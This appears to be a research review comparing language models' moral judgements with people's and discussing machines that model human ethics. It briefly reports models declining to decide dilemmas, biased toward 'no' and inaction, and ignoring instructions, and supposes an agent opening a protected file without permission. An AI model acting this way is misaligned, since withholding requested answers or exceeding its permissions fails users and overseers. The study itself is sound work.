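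Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar wording instead of similar meaning. This fits the two GPT models well but Llama less well, because Llama's ratings changed more than half as much as people's. People also misread sentences. They gave helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection an average rating of 1.76, which suggests that many read it as helping him across. None of the four models is recent, so newer ones may detect such changes more reliably.

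Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed moral dilemmas in ways closer to those used in psychologists' experiments. They took dilemmas about breaking rules such as "do not kill" and spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described more vividly the suffering it would relieve, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. They tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 302 dilemmas, and gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people.

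All three changes made people and most models more willing to break the rule. People's willingness rose by 12 percentage points when the story involved someone close, 10 or 11 when the suffering was vivid, and 8 when the story spelled out the benefits. Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models, usually 5 to 15 points, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and relationships.

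The order of the three effects in people is uncertain. If participants were spread evenly, only about 33 judged each version of a dilemma, so chance could explain the difference between 8 and 12 points. In this experiment, though, a model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether the same changes would affect it. GPT-4o-mini and a small model called OpenHermes both responded to vivid suffering in roughly the same dilemmas as people (correlations of 0.50 and 0.61), yet GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas and OpenHermes on only 35%. For most of the other models Sauter and Schirmer list, the correlations are too small to distinguish from chance with 20 dilemmas.

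Stated consequences affect some models much more than others. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), adding each option's consequences to the prompt changed 3% to 27% of decisions, depending on the model. The same models agreed with people's quick judgements 62% to 88% of the time.

Wu and colleagues gave people and language models dilemmas that varied in how much was at stake. People switched to a more demanding way of deciding when the stakes were higher, but there was only mixed evidence that the models did. There is little reason to expect a model to save effort as people do, because a model that answers in one word does about the same amount of computation whether a sandwich or a life is at stake. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer could spend more effort on serious cases, and researchers could measure this by counting the words.

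### Whether models favour outcomes over rules

Engel and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini 41 moral dilemmas, including the switch, the footbridge and a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use her organs to save five others. Across 20,498 answers, the models chose the sacrifice 64% of the time, compared with an average of 52% for people. GPT-4 chose it in 79% of answers and o3-mini in 76%. Given the overall rate and the number of answers from each model, GPT-3.5 must have chosen it in about 54%, so nearly all of the difference from people came from the two newer models.

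The human figures come partly from Absurd Trolley Problems, a website where visitors may answer for fun, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But some of GPT-4's answers differ greatly from most people's. With no special instructions, it almost always chose to take the organs, although in the footbridge case it usually refused to push the man or gave no decision. The wording may be partly responsible, because the researchers tried to make the dilemmas comparable by adding sentences such as "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients" to stories without a trolley. This could make killing a patient look like the switch case.

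They then tested whether instructions could change the models' answers. One said that human dignity is absolute and that the number of lives saved is irrelevant. Another said that dignity matters but can be weighed against other considerations, and a third said to save as many lives as possible. GPT-3.5 often responded by giving no decision:

| Instruction | GPT-3.5: no decision | GPT-4: chose the sacrifice | o3-mini: chose the sacrifice |
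|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24% | 79% | 76% |
| dignity is absolute | 69% | 70% | 13% |
| weigh dignity against other considerations | 80% | 89% | 73% |
| save as many lives as possible | 5% | 87% | 82% |

Engel and colleagues think GPT-4 and o3-mini failed to weigh the two principles, because they still chose most of the sacrifices. GPT-4 chose more of them than it had without instructions. However, the instruction doesn't specify how much weight to give dignity, so someone could give it some weight and still decide that five lives outweigh one in most of these stories. A better test would vary the number of lives saved and the seriousness of the wrong, because a model that weighs the two principles should accept a worse wrong only if it saves more lives.

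GPT-4's failure to follow the absolute rule is clearer, since it still chose the sacrifice in 70% of answers after an instruction that ruled it out. The improvement in o3-mini suggests that later models follow such instructions better, but does not show what they do without them.

The 2026 version of the study adds four models from other companies. According to its abstract, reproduced in Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the instructions. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo strongly favoured outcomes and responded little to the instructions.

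In other studies, language models did not generally favour outcomes over rules. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) found that models, like people, tended to reject sacrifices in complex dilemmas, but were more sensitive than people to how personal the story was. In Sauter and Schirmer's original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule, and for most companies, newer models did so more firmly than older ones.

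The difference may come from the dilemmas as well as the models. Many of Engel and colleagues' stories state exactly how many people will die, whereas Sauter and Schirmer's also cover rules such as "do not break the law". As with people, the number of sacrifices does not indicate whether GPT-4 responded to the lives saved, ignored the rule or simply favoured action. Dilemmas from the CNI model would help to separate these explanations.

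Companies' choices also seem to matter. The Decoder reports a test in which users asked models to do ethically questionable things, such as bypassing a cancer study's protocol to enrol a child. Claude models from version 4.5 onwards followed rules most strictly, and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of the requests that would break a rule. Among the leading models, xAI's Grok 4.2 gave the most weight to consequences.

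That test did not compare the models with people. Three AI models scored the answers, including Claude Opus 4.7, which was also tested. The test measured what a model would do for a user, which may differ from what it would call acceptable, just as people's choices differ from their judgements. The most recent model named in the comparisons with people described here is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was released before the second half of 2026, so the results may not apply to the latest systems.

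### Whether the language of the question matters

People in different countries accept sacrifices to different degrees. A model that had learned these differences from text might answer more like people in China when asked in Chinese. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared models with people using dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine survey. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey of research, reports that the language of the question mattered, and that models matched people well in some languages and poorly in others. It adds that larger models generally match the overall preferences in the Moral Machine data, but in an exaggerated, almost all-or-nothing form.

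If a language model's moral judgements change with the language of the question, it may have learned the values of different cultures, or it may just be worse at some languages. The change would not make the model resemble a bilingual person, since using a foreign language has little or no effect on most people's moral judgements. The evidence that a model had learned a culture's values would be stronger if its answers in each language shifted in the same direction as people's answers in the countries where that language is spoken.

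*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) introduced UniMoral, a set of dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Some resemble the stories psychologists use, and others come from Reddit. For each dilemma, three speakers of each language chose between two actions. They also filled in questionnaires about their moral and cultural values.

The researchers asked Phi-3.5-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and a small DeepSeek model to predict which action a particular person had chosen. They gave the models the person's answers to a questionnaire, a description the person had written, or some of the person's other choices. Answers about moral values helped most, but even with these the predictions were not significantly better than chance.

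Across this and three related tasks, such as identifying the ethical principle behind a choice, the models did best in English, Spanish and Russian and worst in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Kumar and Jurgens suggest that the models had less good training text in some of these languages. But the questions in each language were about the choices of that language's speakers, so the models could also have done worse in Arabic, for example, because they had less information about Arabic speakers' values. Asking in English about Arabic speakers' choices would help to separate the two explanations.

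UniMoral is also a weak test of whether models know local rules. Kumar and Jurgens wrote or collected the dilemmas in English and then translated them, so the dilemmas are unlikely to include rules like the one in Bhubaneswar against an eldest son cutting his hair the day after his father's death. A model could predict choices in the translated dilemmas well without knowing this rule. It could also know the rule but fail to predict which of two people would break it.

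## What follows for machines that model human ethics

A relief agency could use a program that models moral judgement in three ways: to predict how the public would react if a food convoy went to a different camp, to advise staff on whether to divert the convoy, or to redirect convoys without asking anyone. These jobs need different programs. A program that predicts reactions should reproduce people's mistakes, because the agency needs to know about public anger even if it is unreasonable. A program that advises staff should help them notice such mistakes. A program that acts alone also has to detect when to stop and ask.

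Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that most tests check whether models match human judgements of carefully prepared scenarios. This is a good way to test whether a model can predict those judgements but a poor way to test whether it can give advice, because real users include many irrelevant details when they describe their problems, and an adviser has to work out which facts matter.

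### Predicting people from an average

Imagine a town where half the residents would usually save a child before a pensioner, and the other half would usually do the opposite. Each resident saves the child with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−weight)), where the weight for youth is 2 in the first group and −2 in the second. The first group therefore saves the child 88% of the time, and the second 12%. The average weight is 0, which describes someone equally likely to save either, and no resident is like that. A program that uses the average will correctly predict that half of all choices favour the child, but its predictions for individual residents will be right only half the time. A program that uses each resident's own weight will be right 88% of the time.

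Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, estimate both the average and the spread. They used data from the Moral Machine survey about self-driving cars. Their model describes the characters by features such as being old, female or a doctor. Each person has a weight for each feature, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the weights for everyone it saves. The model then predicts whether the person would have the car swerve:

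P(swerve) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(value of staying − value of swerving))

The model extends Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' hierarchical model of moral learning. It assumes that weights within a group are normally distributed, and estimates how much group members differ on each feature and which weights are correlated. If people who give babies a high weight also give pregnant women a high weight, the model can estimate someone's weight for pregnant women before it has any data on that person's choices about pregnant women.

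Suppose the group's members give youth an average weight of 1, and one person's few choices suggest a weight of 3, with an error variance of 1. If weights in the group also have a variance of 1, the best estimate for this person is 2, halfway between the two. If the group's variance is only 0.25, the estimate falls to 1.4, because a weight of 3 would be very unusual in such a group, so the choices are more likely to be misleading.

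To test the model, Kim and colleagues sampled between 4 and 128 people who had each judged 13 dilemmas. The model learned from everyone's first eight choices and predicted the other five. Its accuracy rose steadily as the sample grew. Kim and colleagues attribute its advantage over simpler models to its use of both individual and group weights. A model with only individual weights did not improve with a larger sample, because it learned nothing about one person from the others.

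Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, do give percentages, for models that make the same prediction for everyone. They used about 12.5 million Moral Machine choices between two groups of pedestrians:

| What the model uses | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| the same weight for every character | 57.1% |
| a separate weight for each kind of character | 73.2% |
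| also, penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| also, six types of dilemma, such as humans against animals | 77.1% |
| a neural network, which finds its own patterns | 77.4% |

Adding two rule-like principles to the value of the lives saved therefore improved accuracy by about three percentage points. The six types of dilemma helped because the weights do not simply add up. In one dilemma, the car could save a pregnant woman crossing illegally only by swerving and killing a cat crossing legally. About 78% of people saved the woman, but the model with two principles predicted 41%, because it subtracted the usual penalties. This fits Shelly Kagan's point that a moral factor can matter in one case and hardly at all in another.

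A model that makes the same prediction for everyone can't do much better than this. If 70% of people make one choice in a dilemma, such a model can be right at most 70% of the time on that dilemma. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) calculates this limit for the Moral Machine from the pooled answers to each dilemma. Exceeding it requires information about individuals.

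### The argument for copying human judgement

Kim and colleagues see their model as a step towards cars with human moral values. The argument that machines should judge as people do needs at least these premises:

- People's moral judgements are stable enough to copy.
- The judgements that researchers record reflect people's values, not the wording of the question or a bias against acting.
- When people disagree, the majority's view has authority over the minority.
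- If people judge that an act is right, a machine should treat it as right.

Repeated CNI tests showed that people's sensitivity to consequences and to norms is fairly stable over a month. Over decades, judgements can change a great deal, as American attitudes to gay people did. A machine that copied the judgements of 1960 would offend many people today. Its designers could keep updating it with people's new judgements, but if many people took its advice, those judgements would partly repeat what it had told them.

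The wording of questions is a more immediate problem. Bartels and Medin found that people with protected values seemed either more or less willing to do harm than others, depending on how the researchers asked. A machine trained on one set of answers would copy the effect of the wording along with the values. Language models can also add biases. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that favoured inaction more than people did, even when acting might help more people. They also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice.

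Even if omission bias reflects a real moral difference for people, that difference may not apply to a self-driving car. The car is more like the driver in Foot's story, who cannot avoid killing somebody, than the bystander at the switch. Its programmers also decide in advance what it will do in both situations, so the penalty for swerving in Agrawal and colleagues' model may not belong in its instructions.

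### Whose judgement to copy

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, designed a system that decides new cases from the preferences of 1.3 million Moral Machine voters. It learns a set of weights for each voter and then averages them. When there were two options, the averaged weights gave the same answer as the individual voters' learned models would collectively give 98.2% of the time. This figure does not measure how often the voters themselves would agree with the system.

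*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines how averaging people's moral preferences affects minorities. It models a population of two groups, with identical preferences within each group, and calculates how often each group gets its way when they disagree. Suppose 70% of people care only about how many lives a car saves, and 30% care only about whether the victims were obeying the law. The average weights are then 0.7 for lives and 0.3 for lawfulness, so the minority wins a dispute only when the difference in lawfulness between the options is more than 2⅓ times the difference in lives. If each difference is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1, this happens in 21% of disputes. That is less than the minority's 30% share of the population, but under a simple majority vote the minority would never win.

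Averaging can also overrule the majority. If 70% of people give youth a weight of 1 and 30% give it −3, the average is −0.2, so the car will save a pensioner before a child. A large weight in these models only means that someone chooses very consistently. It doesn't mean that they care more, which might have made this result seem fair.

A self-driving car has to act even when people disagree about what it should do, and voting is a familiar way to settle disagreements. But democracies also have rights that protect minorities from some majority decisions, and visitors to a website are not an electorate. A majority may also hold a rule that protects only its own members, and copying its judgements would then leave outsiders unprotected.

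*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) criticises the inference that an action is right because people judge it to be right. People's preferences are facts about them, and it is doubtful that adding up such facts can show what anyone ought to do. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the naturalistic fallacy. One could reply that satisfying preferences maximises utility, but then utilitarianism, rather than a survey of preferences, justifies the machine's decision. A utilitarian would also need to know how each outcome affects people's welfare, which respondents don't reveal by saying they would save a doctor before an old man.

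A better reply is that moral judgements are evidence about what is right, even though they can be wrong. Thomson treated them this way when she tested principles against people's reactions to the trolley cases. A judgement is stronger evidence if people still hold it after reflection and after hearing the question in different words. On this view, designers should worry when a machine disagrees with nearly everyone, but they need not make it adopt every majority view.

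Defenders of copying can also argue that people won't trust a machine unless it understands what they find acceptable. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that the public will not widely adopt self-driving cars that lack human moral values. This is a good reason for any machine that makes moral decisions to predict human judgements well, but a machine can predict those judgements without sharing them. A doctor who expects a family to object to a treatment can still recommend it and explain her reasons in advance.

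The hardest objection to answer is that designers who reject the majority's judgement will probably replace it with their own. This is one reason to base decisions on what the people affected would agree to.

### Storing rules, cases or a procedure

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply to AI the psychological theory that people use shortcuts to work out what everyone would agree to. They propose that an AI system aim for the agreement that everyone affected would reach under fair conditions. Because the system can rarely work this out in full, it would choose whether to follow a stored rule, apply the decision from a similar case, or simulate a negotiation. Training a language model on examples of good answers already resembles storing cases.

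In their example, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours agree to a late party on New Year's Eve. A system that stored only the rule would stop the party. One that stored past cases would do the same unless those cases included a similar party. One that treated the rule as a shortcut for working out what the neighbours would agree to could make an exception and still rely on the rule on ordinary nights.

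Agrawal and Danks recommend a similar design but assume that the right act is the one with the best consequences. They compare moral rules to advice for chess players, such as "control the centre". Good players usually follow this advice because they cannot calculate every possible game, but they ignore it when they see a forced checkmate. Deciding what a machine should store therefore does not settle what it should aim for, and two machines with the same rules could make different exceptions.

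Levine and colleagues suggest that a system should choose the method with the highest expected value of

product of everyone's gains − cost of using the method

The product comes from Nash's theory of bargaining. Subtracting a cost from it makes the answer depend on the units. Suppose a rule would leave each of two people 4 units better off, and a simulated bargain would leave each 5 units better off but have a cost 20 units higher. The products are 16 and 25, so the bargain adds only 9, which is less than the extra cost, and the system should follow the rule. If the system measures everything in units a tenth of the size, the products are 1,600 and 2,500. The bargain now adds 900 and the extra cost is 200, so the system should simulate the bargain, although nothing about the situation has changed. Taking the square root of the product, or the nth root for n people, would stop the choice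 of units from affecting the answer. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make the choice between rule and simulation precise.

They tested the general idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner, a research partner, cannot be reached. In half the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved, and in the rest it would slightly benefit only the rule-breaker. They gave four language models instructions to follow rules, to simulate a bargain, or to choose between these methods based on how unusual and serious the case was. A fourth instruction asked only for a verdict.

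Models that followed rules wrote little but did badly when breaking the rule would benefit everyone. Models that simulated bargains were almost always right but wrote the most. Models that chose a method came between the two in both accuracy and length. The instruction to choose a method helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

This is good evidence that language models can follow such instructions, but weak evidence that they make good moral decisions. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and defined them as the results of an ideal bargain, so models that simulated bargains were applying the same definition used to score them. A much simpler instruction, to break a rule only if everyone benefits, might have worked as well. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that future tests need a wider range of cases.

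A simulated agreement also depends on predicting what particular people want, and the small language models that Kumar and Jurgens tested did no better than chance at predicting individuals' choices. If the system wrongly predicts that the file's owner would agree, it will open the file without permission. Levine and colleagues say that systems should sometimes involve the people themselves, especially in new situations that affect many people. For a machine that acts alone, the safest use of simulated bargaining may therefore be to identify cases where it should ask.

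### Considering more people or looking further ahead

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) gives another reason not to copy human judgement. If people's judgements reflect limits on what they can work out, a machine that imitates those judgements may reproduce the effects of limits it does not have. The paper describes moral problems by breadth, which is how many people and relationships a decision-maker considers separately, and depth, which is how far ahead the decision-maker looks.

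With a fixed amount of computation, a machine that considers more people and relationships (breadth) must follow them for fewer steps (depth). In the simplest version of the model by Kanwal and colleagues, the work is roughly breadth multiplied by depth, so a budget of 1,000 operations would let a machine follow 100 people and relationships for 10 steps, or 10 of them for 100 steps. Kanwal and colleagues classify contractualism as narrow but deep, because it examines each person's objections closely, and utilitarianism as broad but shallower.

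They illustrate the cost of looking too briefly with an invented social network of two extremists, two moderates and one user who connects them. A moderator can punish only the extremists or punish the connecting user as well. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Steps considered | Punish only the extremists | Also punish the connecting user |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
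| no limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Punishing the connecting user soon stops extreme views from spreading, but it also causes resentment that later reaches everyone. A moderator who looks only two steps ahead therefore makes the wrong choice. A moderator who treats the two extremists and the connecting user as a single group also chooses wrongly, because they can only punish all three or none.

The example assumes that the moderator knows exactly how resentment spreads. In real life, predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go, so looking further ahead could make decisions worse. Bennis, Medin and Bartels made this point in defence of rules.

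Kanwal and colleagues say that they do not favour any ethical theory, but their model measures mistakes by how much total welfare is lost over time. By this standard, keeping a promise is a mistake if it lowers total welfare even slightly, unless the designer counts the broken promise itself as a loss. Levine and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, treating agreement as the goal and adding up welfare as a shortcut, and more computation cannot settle which view is right.

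### How people respond to machine judgements

For *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 moral scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Another 153 people read a selection of these answers, guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and the reasons. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess. They guessed correctly 64% of the time when the machine answers came from the older version, and 71% when they came from the newer one.

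Participants agreed more with human answers than with machine answers when scenarios raised no moral question. In dilemmas about causing harm in person, such as the footbridge case, they agreed more with the machine answers, although the difference was reliable only for the newer version. That version approved of sacrificing someone less often than people did in these dilemmas, so participants may have preferred its answers for their verdicts rather than their reasoning.

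Words about costs and benefits, such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", predicted disagreement, whereas "murder" predicted agreement. Garcia and colleagues suggest that participants may have disliked cost-benefit reasoning because they expected it from a machine. A dislike of such reasoning would also fit the evidence that people distrust someone who endorses sacrificing one life to save several. But the cost-benefit words appeared most often in dilemmas about causing harm in person, where people tend to reject the sacrifice anyway. A clearer test would give people two justifications for the same verdict in the same dilemma, only one of which mentioned the number of lives.

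Participants also agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whether or not they were right. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. However, participants guessed the source themselves, so some may have decided that a machine wrote an answer because they disliked the answer. Researchers could test this by randomly labelling the same answers "human" or "AI".

Other experiments have found that people rate machine advice highly when they don't know its source. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues had American adults compare students' passages on why an act was or was not wrong with a language model's. According to Garcia and colleagues, participants rated the model's passages higher for intelligence and morality. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes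 this to the writing style. In Garcia and colleagues' main experiment, length, typing errors and use of the first person did not predict agreement. This counts slightly against the style explanation, but these are crude measures of style.

Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports a 2023 experiment that compared ChatGPT with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for The New York Times. Participants who did not know the source preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time. Appiah said this was because the model was persuasive and had found a "cultural average".

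If Appiah is right, readers' preferences are a poor measure of the quality of moral advice, because more people will like advice close to what most of them already think than a good argument for an unusual view. In the town that disagrees about children and pensioners, advice that averaged the residents' views would not even be popular. An adviser there would be more useful if it told residents that they disagree and explained the best reasons on each side.
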